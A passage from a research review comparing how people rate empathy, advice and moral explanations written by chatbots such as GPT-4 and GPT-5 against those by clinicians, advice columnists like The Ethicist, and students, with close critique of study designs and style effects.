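The other dermatology exception is harder to compare with the rest. Li's 2024 study tested Med-PaLM 2, Google's medical model, in live chats that a human expert supervised. Researchers then counted phrases of appreciation, acknowledgment and compassion in the transcripts. The clinicians used more of these phrases in total, but the model used more phrases of compassion. Nobody had asked the model to be empathetic, and the paper doesn't mention blinding. Because the study counted phrases instead of having people rate empathy, it is weak evidence of how empathetic readers would have found the replies.

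Only Maida's 2024 study used a validated questionnaire, the CARE measure, whose ten items add up to a score between 10 and 50. More than 1,100 people with multiple sclerosis scored ChatGPT's answers 1.38 points higher than the neurologists'. That is about 0.14 of a point per item, or 0.15 standard deviations. Satisfaction with the two sets of answers did not differ significantly.

Maida's study used the best scale, CARE, but it does not settle whether home-made scales exaggerate the chatbot's lead. Its participants judged answers to just four questions, and CARE is a questionnaire about consultations. Sweeney, Ng and colleagues describe it in *Role of GP empathy on patient-reported outcomes in telephone consultations* (2026) as validated for face-to-face appointments, where higher scores predict better outcomes for patients. Kokita, Haruna and colleagues (2026), in *Physician-revised AI-generated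 drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, point out that nobody has validated it for text alone. One item is about whether the doctor let you tell your story, which does not fit a single written reply well.

### Patients as raters

Health professionals did much of the rating, and patients might judge empathy differently. In Guo's 2024 study of thyroid questions, patients and surgeons both rated ChatGPT as more empathetic than junior and senior surgeons. The evidence was stronger among patients (P < .001 against P = .007), but P values also depend on the number of ratings, so this doesn't show that patients saw a bigger gap. In the dermatology study, physicians clearly rated the dermatologists higher, and lay raters did too, but their difference wasn't significant. In the English lupus ratings, patients gave GPT-4 a much larger lead than rheumatologists did. Together,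 these results suggest that patients rate the chatbot somewhat more favorably than health professionals do, although the Chinese lupus ratings showed the opposite.

Later studies with patients are also divided. *Patient perceptions of empathy in physician and artificial intelligence chatbot responses* (Chen, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) found that people with cancer rated chatbot replies as more empathetic than physicians'. Chen had told The Hospitalist that this follow-up would reuse the replies from the 2024 study of cancer questions, so it adds new raters but no new replies.

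In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, patients rated answers to questions about weight-loss surgery. They gave the model's answers 4.1 for empathy and the physicians' answers 3.2. On a length scale where 3 was ideal, they rated the model's answers 3.4, a little too long, and the physicians' answers 2.4, too short.

The patient panel in *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients* was less favourable to the chatbot. For messages about patient education, the median empathy score was 4 for both sources, and the distribution slightly favoured the physicians. For messages about medical decisions, the panel rated 49% of the chatbot's replies as untrustworthy or only slightly trustworthy, compared with 7% of the physicians'. The panel may have trusted the chatbot less because the researchers had cut advice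 to see a professional from its replies.

### A second review with mostly the same studies

*Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026) also pooled empathy ratings, with a result of 1.02 (0.44 to 1.60). This isn't independent confirmation of the first review, because three of the four pooled studies (the German website, multiple sclerosis and autism) are also in the table above.

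The fourth study, *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), compared ChatGPT with gastroenterologists on inflammatory bowel disease. It came out after Howcroft and colleagues had finished searching, and it is the only new study in the second pool. It found practically no lead for ChatGPT, which averaged 3.98 for empathy against the specialists' 3.95 and came across as less empathetic in excerpts from longer consultations. In their methods, however, Richter and colleagues list the Reddit study instead of this one. If that list is correct, the second pool contains no new studies.

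The two reviews' figures also differ. Without the bowel disease study, Richter and colleagues' average rises to about 1.25. Howcroft and colleagues' values for the remaining three studies are 1.44 (the German study), 0.15 and 0.80, which average 1.25 only if the German study gets at least 70% of the weight. The two teams must have extracted different figures from the same papers. Richter and colleagues did not preregister their protocol and used no formal tool to assess bias. Heterogeneity in their pool was lower than in the larger review but still substantial (I² = 73%).

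The review reports that evaluators in the autism study rated ChatGPT as more empathetic than the physicians. Yet when they had to choose one answer, they preferred the physicians' in 46.9% of cases, ChatGPT's in 34.9%, and that of ERNIE Bot, a Chinese chatbot, in the rest. They also found the physicians' answers slightly more useful.

Neither review compares spoken empathy. The reception study turned the model's text into audio for patients, but the raters saw only the transcript. These results therefore don't cover empathy in speech or in person, which is how doctors deliver much of their care and where tone and pauses convey a good deal of the empathy.

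### GPT-5 against clinicians

A study's publication date is a poor guide to which model it tested. Muthukumar's *Empathy AI in healthcare*, published in December 2025, used chats with ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude from January 2024. Thirty raters gave each chatbot an average of 4.1 for compassion and health professionals 2.6. Muthukumar recruited the professionals online for modest pay, and they spent 8 to 15 minutes on nine replies, less than two minutes per reply. *When AI speaks like a specialist*, from October 2025, tested GPT-4. It didn't measure empathy, but its physician raters scored the chatbot's answers about bowel disease slightly above the specialists' overall (4.28 against 4.05). They correctly identified only 33% of the chatbot's answers, which suggests that blinding can work better than critics of the Reddit study assumed.

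Two studies used GPT-5, and both compared the AI and human answers on more equal terms. In *Patients Prefer Human Empathy, but Not Always Human Wording*, Samardzic, Curkovic and colleagues (2025) studied 129 patients at an emergency eye clinic in Croatia. Each patient read two explanations of their own visit, one by the treating ophthalmologist and one that GPT-5 had written from the facts in the ophthalmologist's note. Studies in this literature rarely use the recipients of the explanations as raters. Both texts had the same headings and layout and, where feasible, were 130 to 150 words long.

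The patients rated the ophthalmologists' texts as more empathetic than GPT-5's, by 4.30 to 3.97. This difference of 0.33 (95% interval 0.22 to 0.44) is about 0.46 standard deviations, in the opposite direction to the pooled result. Clarity, trust, usefulness and the other ratings did not differ significantly. 47 patients preferred the clinician's text, 43 preferred GPT-5's and 39 preferred neither.

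The facts came from the same note, so the substance was nearly equal and the patients were mostly comparing wording. GPT-5 had no advantage in wording, but its instructions left little room for the sympathy that chatbots usually offer. It was told to use a warm tone, but every heading was prescribed and it could not add a closing remark. The patients had also just met the ophthalmologist and may have recognised something of the conversation in the text.

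Kokita and colleagues studied answers to questions from patients and families at the end of life in intensive care. Experienced intensivists in Japan answered 15 questions from three invented cases and were instructed to be clear and empathetic. GPT-5, also prompted to be empathetic, answered the same questions. Fifteen physicians, 15 nurses and 15 laypeople rated the answers without knowing their source.

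The table gives median ratings on a scale of 1 to 5. The last column is for GPT-5 drafts revised by a different group of intensivists.

| | Physician alone | GPT-5 alone | Physician revising GPT-5's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy, rated by health professionals | 3.2 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Empathy, rated by laypeople | 3.0 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| Medical validity, rated by health professionals | 3.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |

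In the main analysis, GPT-5 and the physicians did not differ significantly on any of the three measures. In a second analysis, which used every individual rating, GPT-5 scored higher on empathy by 0.12 points among professionals and 0.22 among laypeople, and lower on medical validity by 0.17. These gaps are small compared with the 1.50 points on Reddit.

The physicians also wrote more than the chatbot this time, with a median of 336 Japanese characters against 234. But longer answers did not get higher ratings, and adjusting for length barely changed the results. The likelier reason the physicians did better is that they had been asked to be empathetic, although the study had no comparison group of physicians without that instruction.

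The revised drafts beat both, with a large lead on empathy. Kokita and colleagues are careful not to credit this to the combination of human and machine. Different physicians wrote the two sets of human answers, and the revised answers went through two stages of writing. A physician revising a colleague's draft might have done equally well.

These two studies show that the chatbot's lead can disappear when clinicians write under similar conditions. They don't show that GPT-5's writing is less empathetic than GPT-4's, because neither study included an older model or compared GPT-5's usual, unconstrained answers with a busy doctor's ordinary messages.

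## Personal and ethical dilemmas: GPT models against newspaper columnists

Newspaper columnists should be harder to beat than physicians who answer strangers online, because columnists are professional writers whose job is to answer strangers' letters. In *ChatGPT’s advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023) chose columnists for a related reason. They thought it inappropriate to compare a chatbot's empathy with that of the physicians on Reddit, who often weren't trying to be empathetic.

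### Ten columns and a word limit

Howe and colleagues picked five questions at random from each of ten well-known advice columns, among them *Dear Abby*, *Ask a Manager*, *Miss Manners* and *The Ethicist*. In June 2023 they put each question to GPT-4 in a fresh session, with no instruction except to respond. About 400 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, each read one question with the columnist's and GPT-4's answers. They chose which answer was more balanced, more complete, more empathetic, more helpful and better.

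ChatGPT won on all five. But its answers averaged 281 words, compared with 142 for the columnists, so Howe and colleagues repeated the survey with about 400 more raters and told ChatGPT to use fewer words than the columnist had. The averages were almost equal (143 and 142 words), and ChatGPT won on all five again. This is a better control than recounting the Reddit votes for only the longer physician replies, because the chatbot had to match the length the human had chosen.

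Howe and colleagues show the size of the lead only in a chart, but it can be worked out from their test statistics. If a share p of n raters choose ChatGPT, the statistic for the difference from an even split is

t = (p − 0.5) / √(p(1 − p) / (n − 1))

In the second survey, n was 400 and t was 10.2 for the "better" answer, which gives a p of about 0.73. The formula also reproduces the two percentages that the paper does print for that survey, so the other results should be close:

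| Second survey, equal average length | Approximate share choosing ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| More complete | 77% |
| More balanced | 75% |
| More helpful | 74% |
| Better | 73% |
| More empathetic | 69% |

A share of 73% is 1.0 in log-odds, compared with 1.30 for all the Reddit votes. Empathy was ChatGPT's weakest result here, whereas on Reddit its lead was larger for empathy than for quality. That fits the argument that columnists try harder than physicians to sound caring. But the five shares are so close that raters may have based all five judgments on one overall impression.

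Some of the ten columnists may not have been aiming for empathy. Readers of *Miss Manners*, an etiquette column, and *Ask a Manager*, a workplace column, may want a brisk answer. The study used five questions per column, which is too few to show whether ChatGPT did better against some columnists than others.

After choosing, the raters learned that a computer had written one of the answers and tried to identify it. They were right 54% of the time in the first survey and 49% in the second, no better than guessing. When asked who they would want to answer a social dilemma of their own, 77% chose a human in the first survey and 85% in the second. Howe and colleagues suggest that more people might have accepted a computer if they had known who wrote the answer they had just preferred.

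### GPT-4 in the style of The Ethicist

Kwame Anthony Appiah, a professor of philosophy and law at New York University, has written *The Ethicist* for the New York Times since 2015. He sets a high standard for a chatbot to meet. The Library of Congress gave him one of the highest honours in the humanities partly because of the column, according to WUKY's *Professor and NYT 'Ethicist' Kwame Anthony Appiah wins Kluge Prize* (2024).

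*Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?* (Terwiesch and Meincke, 2023) used the 20 dilemmas that the column ran from May to August 2023. The training data for its version of GPT-4 ended in September 2021, so the model could not have seen Appiah's answers. The questions in Howe and colleagues' study went back to November 2019, so the model in that study may have seen some of the published answers.

Terwiesch and Meincke, both at the Wharton business school, also tried to remove the difference in style. They gave GPT-4 Appiah's reply to another letter as an example and told it to write three or four long paragraphs in the first person. They then adjusted the instructions until the format matched, without assessing the quality of the advice. GPT-4's answers averaged 323 words and Appiah's 343.

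Three panels judged the answers without knowing who wrote them: 100 paid participants from the website Prolific, a group of Wharton MBA students, and experts in ethical decision-making. Some members of each panel rated single answers for usefulness from 1 to 7. The others saw both answers and had to pick the more useful one. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch later published these results in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (2026), as the pilot for a larger experiment. The average ratings below come from the working paper. The forced choices come from the 2026 paper, and their confidence intervals are converted here from log-odds to percentages.

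| | Online participants | MBA students | Ethics experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of Appiah's advice | 5.05 | 4.27 | 4.94 |
| Usefulness of GPT-4's advice | 5.06 | 4.21 | 4.92 |
| Forced choices for GPT-4 | 59.6% | 51.3% | 55.5% |
| 95% interval for the forced choices | 53% to 67% | 43% to 60% | 34% to 75% |

The usefulness ratings were practically equal. Across all panels, raters chose GPT-4's answer in 57% of the forced choices. This lead was small but statistically significant, and it came mostly from the online participants.

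The ratings and the choices are compatible. A 57% chance of winning corresponds to a standardised mean difference of about 0.25, on the same bell-curve assumption as before. The interval Meincke and colleagues report for the ratings runs from 0.16 in Appiah's favour to 0.30 in GPT-4's, so a lead of that size could easily have gone undetected in the ratings.

The experts' result deserves little weight. Meincke and colleagues invited 18 people (13 academics, four pastors and a rabbi), and 17 responded. Six gave ratings and 11 made choices, so the 55.5% represents 61 of 110 choices. The interval includes both a two-to-one preference for Appiah and a three-to-one preference for GPT-4. In Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, Meincke called this group "probably the gold standard". Their qualifications may justify the phrase, but 11 people are too few to establish that experts find the two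 kinds of advice equally good.

In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed mental health clinicians compared a GPT-4 chatbot's advice with experts' answers from a Swedish newspaper's advice column. They rated the chatbot's advice as comparable or better in scientific quality and empathy. They couldn't tell the sources apart, but gave higher ratings to answers they believed an expert had written. This belief may have raised their ratings, or they may have assumed that answers they liked came from an expert.

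### One letter and two answers

Terwiesch and Meincke print one of the dilemmas with GPT-4's full answer. A 44-year-old man has been with his spouse for 15 years and receives $25,000 a month from a trust fund. The spouse, a doctor who works long hours, thinks he is a consultant. His family has always advised him to keep the money secret, but the secret is becoming hard to bear, and he asks whether he should reveal it.

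GPT-4 replied that trust is the foundation of a relationship and that hiding the fund breaches it. It suggested a sympathetic motive, that he wanted to be loved for himself and not for his money. But it pointed out that the secret had kept his spouse from making informed decisions about their life together, including how hard to work. It ended by praising his move towards honesty and telling him to trust in his partner's love, which had grown without any knowledge of the fund.

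Appiah also favoured telling the truth. According to YourTango's *Man Asks How To Confess To His Spouse*, he warned the man not to "expect an easy ride", because his spouse would have reason to wonder what else he had hidden and why he hadn't trusted them. He suggested the couple see a counsellor.

The two answers agree on the main recommendation and differ mostly in how they prepare the man for the conversation. GPT-4's point about the doctor's working hours is good because it identifies a specific harm the deception may have caused. Its closing reassurance is weaker. The spouse did come to love the man without knowing about the money, but also while believing something false about what he did all day, and discovering that could damage the love. Appiah's warning and the referral to a counsellor seem more useful to someone about to confess.

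A rater who only imagines being the husband might still prefer the reassurance, because it is pleasant to read and the rater won't have to face the spouse. Terwiesch and Meincke recognised this limit. Ideally they would have asked the letter writers themselves, but the column keeps them anonymous, so the raters had to imagine being in their place.

### Choosing before and after reading the advice

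The main experiment in Meincke and colleagues' paper comes close to testing the suggestion that Howe and colleagues had made. It used the same 20 dilemmas and 642 new participants from Prolific, who each saw five dilemmas under one of three conditions:

| What participants saw | Choices for the AI |
|---|---|
| The dilemma only | 27.4% |
| The dilemma and both answers, with the true authors named | 46.8% |
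| The dilemma and both answers, without the authors | 53.7% |

The result in the first row is similar to that of the earlier survey, in which about a fifth of raters wanted a computer to answer their own question. Participants chose the AI much more often after they had read its advice. Meincke and colleagues conclude that seeing good advice reduces algorithm aversion, the reluctance to rely on a machine even when it performs well.

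That conclusion is less secure than it seems, because the two groups answered different questions. People who saw only the dilemma said whether they would prefer advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT, while people who saw the answers said which one was more useful to the letter writer. Someone could find GPT-4's answer more useful and still want to take a real problem to a person. Meincke and colleagues note that the increase from 27.4% to 46.8% may be partly due to the change in wording.

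The last two rows differ only in whether the authors were named, so the gap of 6.9 percentage points estimates the effect of the source label. With the authors named, participants rated Appiah's advice 0.28 points higher than GPT-4's on the seven-point scale. But without the names, they rated GPT-4's advice 0.11 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance. The label had a similar effect on ratings in Ruben and colleagues' Reddit experiment, but the chatbot's lead there was too large for the label to reverse.

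The 53.7% is also lower than the 59.6% the online panel gave GPT-4 in the pilot. The pilot took place in 2023 and, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the second study in 2025. Perhaps people had become less impressed by chatbot prose as they got used to it. The drop could also be due to chance or careless answering. A programming error removed the planned attention checks, and the one remaining check asked participants to write the sum of 3 and 2.

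How often raters preferred the AI depended heavily on the dilemma. In Meincke and colleagues' statistical model, the estimated standard deviation of this preference between dilemmas is 0.617 in log-odds. Under blinding, that puts the AI's share at about 69% for a dilemma one standard deviation above the average and 39% for a dilemma one standard deviation below. Another set of 20 letters could therefore have produced a small majority for Appiah.

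In four dilemmas, participants who had read the advice chose the AI less often than those who hadn't. One dilemma was about moving beach gear that people leave to claim a spot, and another was about paying admission to a historical site linked to the Confederacy. Meincke and colleagues observe that these four dilemmas were less emotional than the rest, and that Appiah had said clearly what to do while GPT-4 stayed abstract. They noticed this pattern after seeing the results, and it covers only four letters, but it is one of the few hints about what raters wanted from the advice.

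### GPT-4o against the same column

Danica Dillion, Kurt Gray and colleagues compared Appiah's advice with that of a newer model, GPT-4o, in a 2024 preprint that *Scientific Reports* published in 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* describes two experiments. In the first, 501 American adults rated moral explanations by GPT-3.5 slightly higher than those by other members of the public. In the second, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from *The Ethicist*. They found GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, but there was no significant difference in nuance.

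The raters could often identify the AI's text, unlike those in Howe and colleagues' surveys. GPT-4o also used more moral and positive language than Appiah. According to The Decoder, this could explain part, but not all, of its advantage.

The difference between this result and the tie in the Wharton ratings does not show that GPT-4 lost its advantage when it had to write like Appiah. The studies also differ in the model, the dilemmas, the raters and the question, and advice can be moral, trustworthy and correct without being much use to the person who asked. GPT-4 may not have lost its advantage at all, since the Wharton ratings leave room for a small GPT-4 lead, and the lay participants in the pilot preferred its advice when they had to choose, even though it was imitating Appiah.

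The Wharton pilot is more closely comparable with Howe and colleagues' second survey. Both used GPT-4, lay raters, forced choices and answers of about the same average length as the humans'. In Howe and colleagues' survey, ChatGPT wrote in its own style and won about 73% of the choices against ten columnists (log-odds of 1.0). In the Wharton pilot, it imitated Appiah and won 59.6% against him (log-odds of 0.4). The imitation may have reduced GPT-4's lead, or Appiah may simply write better advice than the average columnist. Separating these explanations would require one model to answer the same letters with and without the sample of Appiah's prose. The dispute over GPT-4's explanations of moral judgements, which raters compared with students' explanations, centres on a similar problem of writing style.

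The studies also differ in training data. Meincke and colleagues point out that GPT-4o's knowledge extends into the period from which Dillion and colleagues took their dilemmas. The model may therefore have been trained on some of Appiah's answers, in which case raters were partly comparing his answers with a paraphrase of them. This would help explain why the two scored so closely, but not why the model scored higher. The Wharton study has a weaker form of the problem. Terwiesch and Meincke think it highly likely that GPT-4's training data included Appiah's earlier work, which could have taught the model his way of reasoning even though the 20 letters were new to it.

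### What a newspaper column is for

A columnist writes for everyone who reads the paper as well as for the person who sent the letter. Ara's *Discussing the most secret confessions of newspaper readers* calls *The Ethicist* one of the New York Times's most entertaining and talked-about sections. Appiah has also said that he wants to show readers how to think about questions that arise in their own lives. An answer can interest or teach other readers without being the most useful one for the letter writer. All three studies had raters judge the answers as advice, so Appiah got no direct credit for interesting or teaching other readers.

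The choice of letters reflects the same purpose. Current Affairs' *The Bourgeois Morality of 'The Ethicist'* (2024) complains that the column favours the minor worries of comfortable people and ignores large injustices. The 20 Wharton dilemmas partly support this, since two are about Taylor Swift tickets. But another is about witnessing a parent abuse a sibling, and one comes from a man who is raising three grandchildren while his wife lives in an institution. The sample covers a fair range of private life but almost no decisions in medicine, law or public policy, where Meincke and colleagues think their findings have important implications.

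Current Affairs also rejects several of Appiah's answers outright, including his view that people shouldn't shoplift from companies that mistreat their workers. Such disagreements show why *The Ethicist* is an awkward benchmark. Appiah's published replies are one thoughtful person's views, and they can't be checked against evidence the way a medical answer can.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made nearly the opposite complaint in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*. He thought it "wrongheaded" to assume that the average judgement of crowd workers casually evaluating a situation is more reliable than Appiah's own. He said a rater who reads quickly might have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah had thought about at length.

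The working paper's figures support his point about speed. Online participants who chose between two answers took a median of 29 minutes for about ten dilemmas and a short survey, or less than three minutes per dilemma. The two answers together averaged 666 words, and the trust-fund letter adds about 170. Reading all of that takes about three and a half minutes at 240 words a minute, an ordinary speed. The typical online participant must therefore have read fast or skimmed. Even the experts, reading at that speed, would have had less than half a minute left for each choice.

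Terwiesch and Meincke respond that they never set out to measure moral wisdom. They write that most ethical dilemmas have no single best solution, so the sensible measure is how useful the advice seems to the person facing the dilemma. Terwiesch told Knowledge at Wharton that the study did not test whether AI has moral capabilities, and that in his opinion it has none. This is a fair reply to part of Marcus's criticism. But the 2026 paper refers to "expert-like quality" and includes the claim that the models can produce high-quality ethical reasoning, which is more than ratings of usefulness can show.

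Terwiesch and Meincke also anticipate the objection that raters choosing at random would have produced the same tie. They reply that the online participants showed a significant preference, and that the experts were well paid and found it hard to guess which answers were AI-generated. The preference is good evidence that the online participants didn't choose at random. The point about the experts doesn't help much, because they could have worked conscientiously and still been unable to tell better advice from worse. Evidence that the experts agreed with one another about which answers were good would have been more convincing.

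Maximilian Maier, who has studied biases in the moral advice of language models, told PsyPost (*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*) that advice rated slightly higher than an expert ethicist's is not necessarily better. In his research, the models favoured inaction over action more strongly than people do, and had a systematic yes–no bias that people lack. Biases like these only become visible across many answers, so someone who reads a single well-written reply is unlikely to notice them.

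The researchers share some of the critics' concern about style. Terwiesch told Scientific American that the appeal of a model's moral advice is hard to separate from its delivery, because a persuasive writer can convince people that the advice is good. Meincke and colleagues list the same problem among their limitations. Matching the format and length of Appiah's answers reduced the problem, but a text can follow his paragraphing and still be smoother or more flattering than his.

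Terwiesch told Knowledge at Wharton that Appiah attributed the result to the AI's persuasiveness and to a "cultural average" it had found through its broad training. Terwiesch agreed. The working paper also raises the concern that RLHF may have taught GPT-4 to be agreeable and avoid controversial statements, and it proposes testing models that haven't had this training.

Averaging the scores also favours agreeable advice. Terwiesch and Meincke imagine giving someone two contrasting pieces of advice, one scoring 1 out of 7 and the other 7, instead of one conventional answer scoring 5. The pair averages only 4, so a study like theirs would rank it lower, even though the person could ignore the bad advice with little trouble and keep the good.

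## Moral explanations by GPT-4 and the dispute over writing style

The studies of advice columns left open how much of GPT-4's success came from its prose. The same question is in dispute for a study with much weaker human competitors. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked adults in the United States to compare two explanations of why an act was or wasn't wrong, one by GPT-4 and one by a university student. The students were taking an introductory philosophy course, so the result can't show how GPT-4 compares with a trained ethicist. Raters preferred GPT-4's explanations, and a published response attributes this to style.

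In a Turing test, a computer passes if human judges can't tell its answers from a person's. Allen, Varner and Zinser proposed a moral version in 2000, in which the judges try to tell a machine's moral arguments from a human's. A machine could fail this test by arguing noticeably better than people do, so Allen and his colleagues also proposed a comparative Moral Turing Test, in which judges say which answers are more moral, and the machine passes if its answers are rated at least as highly as the human's. Because passing depends only on the judges' opinion, a machine that argues badly but convincingly could pass. Aharoni and colleagues raise this worry themselves, citing the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as persuasion without regard for truth.

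### Ten pairs of explanations

The explanations dealt with ten short scenarios. In five of them, someone did something seriously wrong, for example by robbing a passerby at gunpoint or shooting a dog. In the other five, someone only broke a social convention, for example by eating with their fingers in a restaurant.

The selection of answers favoured the students. Sixty-eight of them explained in a few sentences why each act was or wasn't wrong, and two trained raters picked the best answer for each scenario. The raters considered whether an answer gave a moral reason, how good it seemed and how much they agreed with it. The researchers used GPT-4's first answer every time. They corrected grammar on both sides and deleted phrases such as "in my opinion", which GPT-4 had used to start almost every answer.

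GPT-4's first attempts were much longer than the students' answers, so Aharoni and colleagues told it to be direct and use at most 600 characters. Its answers still averaged 405 characters, compared with 324 for the students', and its shortest was 331. The researchers didn't shorten the answers further because they wanted to keep GPT-4's natural way of answering.

The two answers about the robbery illustrate the difference. The student wrote that the robber had hurt an innocent man, whether or not he pulled the trigger, and had taken a hard-working person's money to feed his addiction. GPT-4 wrote that he had violated the passerby's right to safety and personal autonomy, and that spending the money on drugs would perpetuate "a cycle of addiction and harm". Both condemn the robbery for its effect on the victim and for its purpose, but GPT-4's answer is more formal and names the right violated,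 while the student's is more indignant and assumes that the victim was hard-working, which the scenario doesn't mention.

### How much better GPT-4 did

The final sample was 286 people, chosen to resemble the US adult population in age, gender and ethnicity. (The abstract gives 299, which matches the number before the researchers excluded 13 people for wrong answers to check questions.) Nobody told the participants at this stage that a computer had written any of the passages. For each pair of passages, they answered ten questions, such as which passage they agreed with more and which author was more virtuous, and could state no preference.

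The table shows the average number of times participants chose GPT-4 minus the number of times they chose the student. A positive number favours GPT-4, and the maximum is 10. Aharoni and colleagues subtracted in the opposite order, so their figures have the opposite sign. The last column divides the average lead by the standard deviation between participants.

| Question | GPT-4's average lead over ten pairs | Lead in standard deviations |
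|---|---|---|
| More intelligent | 2.96 | 1.13 |
| More rational | 2.40 | 0.86 |
| Agree with more | 2.10 | 0.74 |
| More trustworthy | 1.54 | 0.67 |
| More virtuous | 1.17 | 0.50 |
| Fairer | 1.12 | 0.45 |
| A better person | 1.08 | 0.45 |
| More compassionate | −0.01 | 0.00 |

The first seven leads are statistically significant, but the differences on the other two questions, about bias and emotion, are not. GPT-4 therefore had no significant lead in compassion, whereas empathy was ChatGPT's strong point on Reddit. One likely reason is that these explanations weren't addressed to anyone in trouble, so they gave little occasion for sympathy.

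Across all ten questions, Aharoni and colleagues report a large effect (r = 0.64), but the typical participant's preference was modest. GPT-4's median overall lead was 1.40, or about 5.7 pairs to the students' 4.3 for someone who always chose a side. The effect can be large when the lead is small because r measures how consistently people leaned towards GPT-4. It is calculated by dividing a test statistic (10.88) by the square root of the number of participants, and it would be close to its maximum if every participant had favoured GPT-4 by six pairs to four.

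### Guessing which answer came from GPT-4

After rating all the pairs, participants said who they thought had written the passages. They could pick high school students, undergraduates or philosophy graduate students, or name another source. More than half picked undergraduates, and only seven people suggested an AI. AI wasn't among the listed options, so a few more may have vaguely suspected one and picked something else.

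The researchers then revealed that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair and showed the pairs again. Participants identified GPT-4's passage an average of 71% of the time, ranging from 58% for a scenario about setting a fire to 82% for one about trying on a shirt in a store. Their accuracy was not significantly related to their recent use of chatbots.

When asked how the passages differed, 70% of participants named word choice, 70% named length, and 58% named how emotional the explanation was. These answers are weak evidence of what participants relied on, because they gave them after learning about the chatbot. For instance, 37% named grammar, although the researchers had corrected the grammar in both sets of passages.

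Aharoni and colleagues suggest that participants may have recognized GPT-4's passages by their higher quality, but their own results give some reason to doubt this. GPT-4's lead in quality was larger for serious wrongs than for breaches of convention, so its passages about serious wrongs should have been easier to spot. Participants did slightly worse on them (70% against 73%).

Hardly anyone seems to have used the clues in the text until they knew an AI was involved, so suspicion of AI can't explain much of the ratings in this study. Suspicion is harder to rule out in other blinded studies. The clinicians who rated the Reddit replies were co-authors and presumably knew that a chatbot had written one reply in each pair, so they were more like participants in the second stage of this experiment than in the first.

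In the advice-column surveys, Howe and colleagues' raters knew that an AI was involved but still did no better than guessing which answer it wrote. Columnists write more polished prose than undergraduates, which would make GPT-4's answers stand out less. Those raters also saw only one pair of answers, while people who read ten passages by the same model have a chance to notice patterns in its writing.

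In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) told participants from the start that some answers came from AI and paid them for correctly guessing which ones. The study used two older GPT-3.5 models, davinci-002 and davinci-003. Participants guessed correctly 64% of the time in the set with davinci-002 and 71% in the set with davinci-003. They also agreed less with answers they believed an AI had written, whether or not one had. Garcia and colleagues interpret this as bias against AI, but some participants may have disliked an answer first and then guessed that an AI had written it.

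### Whether style caused the higher ratings

In November 2025, *Scientific Reports*, the journal that ran the original study, published the response, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*. The title makes a causal claim, but the abstract summarises Aharoni and colleagues' design and results and doesn't describe a new experiment.

Measuring the style of the ten pairs would not justify the word "drives", because GPT-4's passages differ from the students' in vocabulary, length and reasons, and ten pairs are too few to separate their effects statistically. Only an experiment that changes the wording but keeps the reasons could show that style is the cause.

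The original results fit a stylistic explanation fairly well. GPT-4's largest leads were in how intelligent and rational it seemed, and formal prose tends to give that impression. In the robbery pair, GPT-4 and the human writer both condemn the act for similar reasons, so a rater who agreed more with GPT-4 was probably responding to small differences in argument or to the wording.

The larger lead for serious wrongs is harder to explain by style alone, because GPT-4 presumably wrote in much the same style about all ten scenarios. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have justified its verdicts on these acts more impartially and with more nuance. But solemn language may also suit a discussion of armed robbery better than one of wearing a T-shirt to a funeral.

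Aharoni and colleagues had anticipated part of the criticism. They recommended repeating the study with passages of more equal length, and suggested having people and models express their moral responses as illustrations to avoid the influence of writing style. They also pointed out that style and content are hard to separate in principle, because readers use word choice to work out what a text means. The robbery pair illustrates this. "A violation of the passerby's right to safety" is more formal than saying that the robber hurt an innocent man, but it also describes more precisely what is wrong with threatening someone who escapes uninjured.

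Garcia and colleagues came closer to the experiment needed to test the causal claim. They collected answers to 60 dilemmas and everyday choices from 30 people and from the two models. Each answer consisted of a yes or no and a justification, and new participants said whether they agreed with each part. In "personal" dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to save five others, participants agreed more with the AI answers than with the human ones. For everyday choices that raised no moral question, they agreed more with the human answers.

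The researchers then had GPT-3.5 rewrite davinci-002's justifications to sound human. It had to keep the meaning, use simple language, stay under 120 characters and include an occasional spelling mistake. Participants found the rewritten answers harder to identify as AI, and in the personal dilemmas they no longer agreed more with the AI. Garcia and colleagues conclude that linguistic quality probably influences how acceptable a moral judgement seems.

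The rewriting result is weaker support for a causal effect of style than it appears. In the personal dilemmas, davinci-002's lead was 0.31 standard deviations before the rewriting and 0.10 after it, and neither lead was statistically significant. The test that did find a difference compared all three sets of answers at once, including those from davinci-003, whose answers had the largest lead and were not rewritten. A limit of 120 characters also leaves room for about one reason, so the rewriting must have removed some substance along with the style.

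Davinci-003's lead may have come from its verdicts. The agreement score averages participants' agreement with the yes-or-no verdict and with the justification. In the personal dilemmas, davinci-003 was less likely than the human respondents to endorse harming one person to save others. Participants who thought such acts were wrong would have agreed with it more often, regardless of its writing style.

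Another analysis by Garcia and colleagues counts against the simplest stylistic explanations. Longer text and fewer typos made participants more likely to guess that an AI had written an answer, but neither had a detectable effect on agreement. Using the first person made an answer seem human and was linked to agreement only in the rewritten set. However, style could matter more when people judge an author's intelligence than when they decide whether they agree with a verdict on a dilemma.

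It is plausible that raters preferred GPT-4's explanations because of their style, but the evidence shows only that the style was different. Raters could also have preferred them because they were better explanations.

### Preferred answers that seem less human

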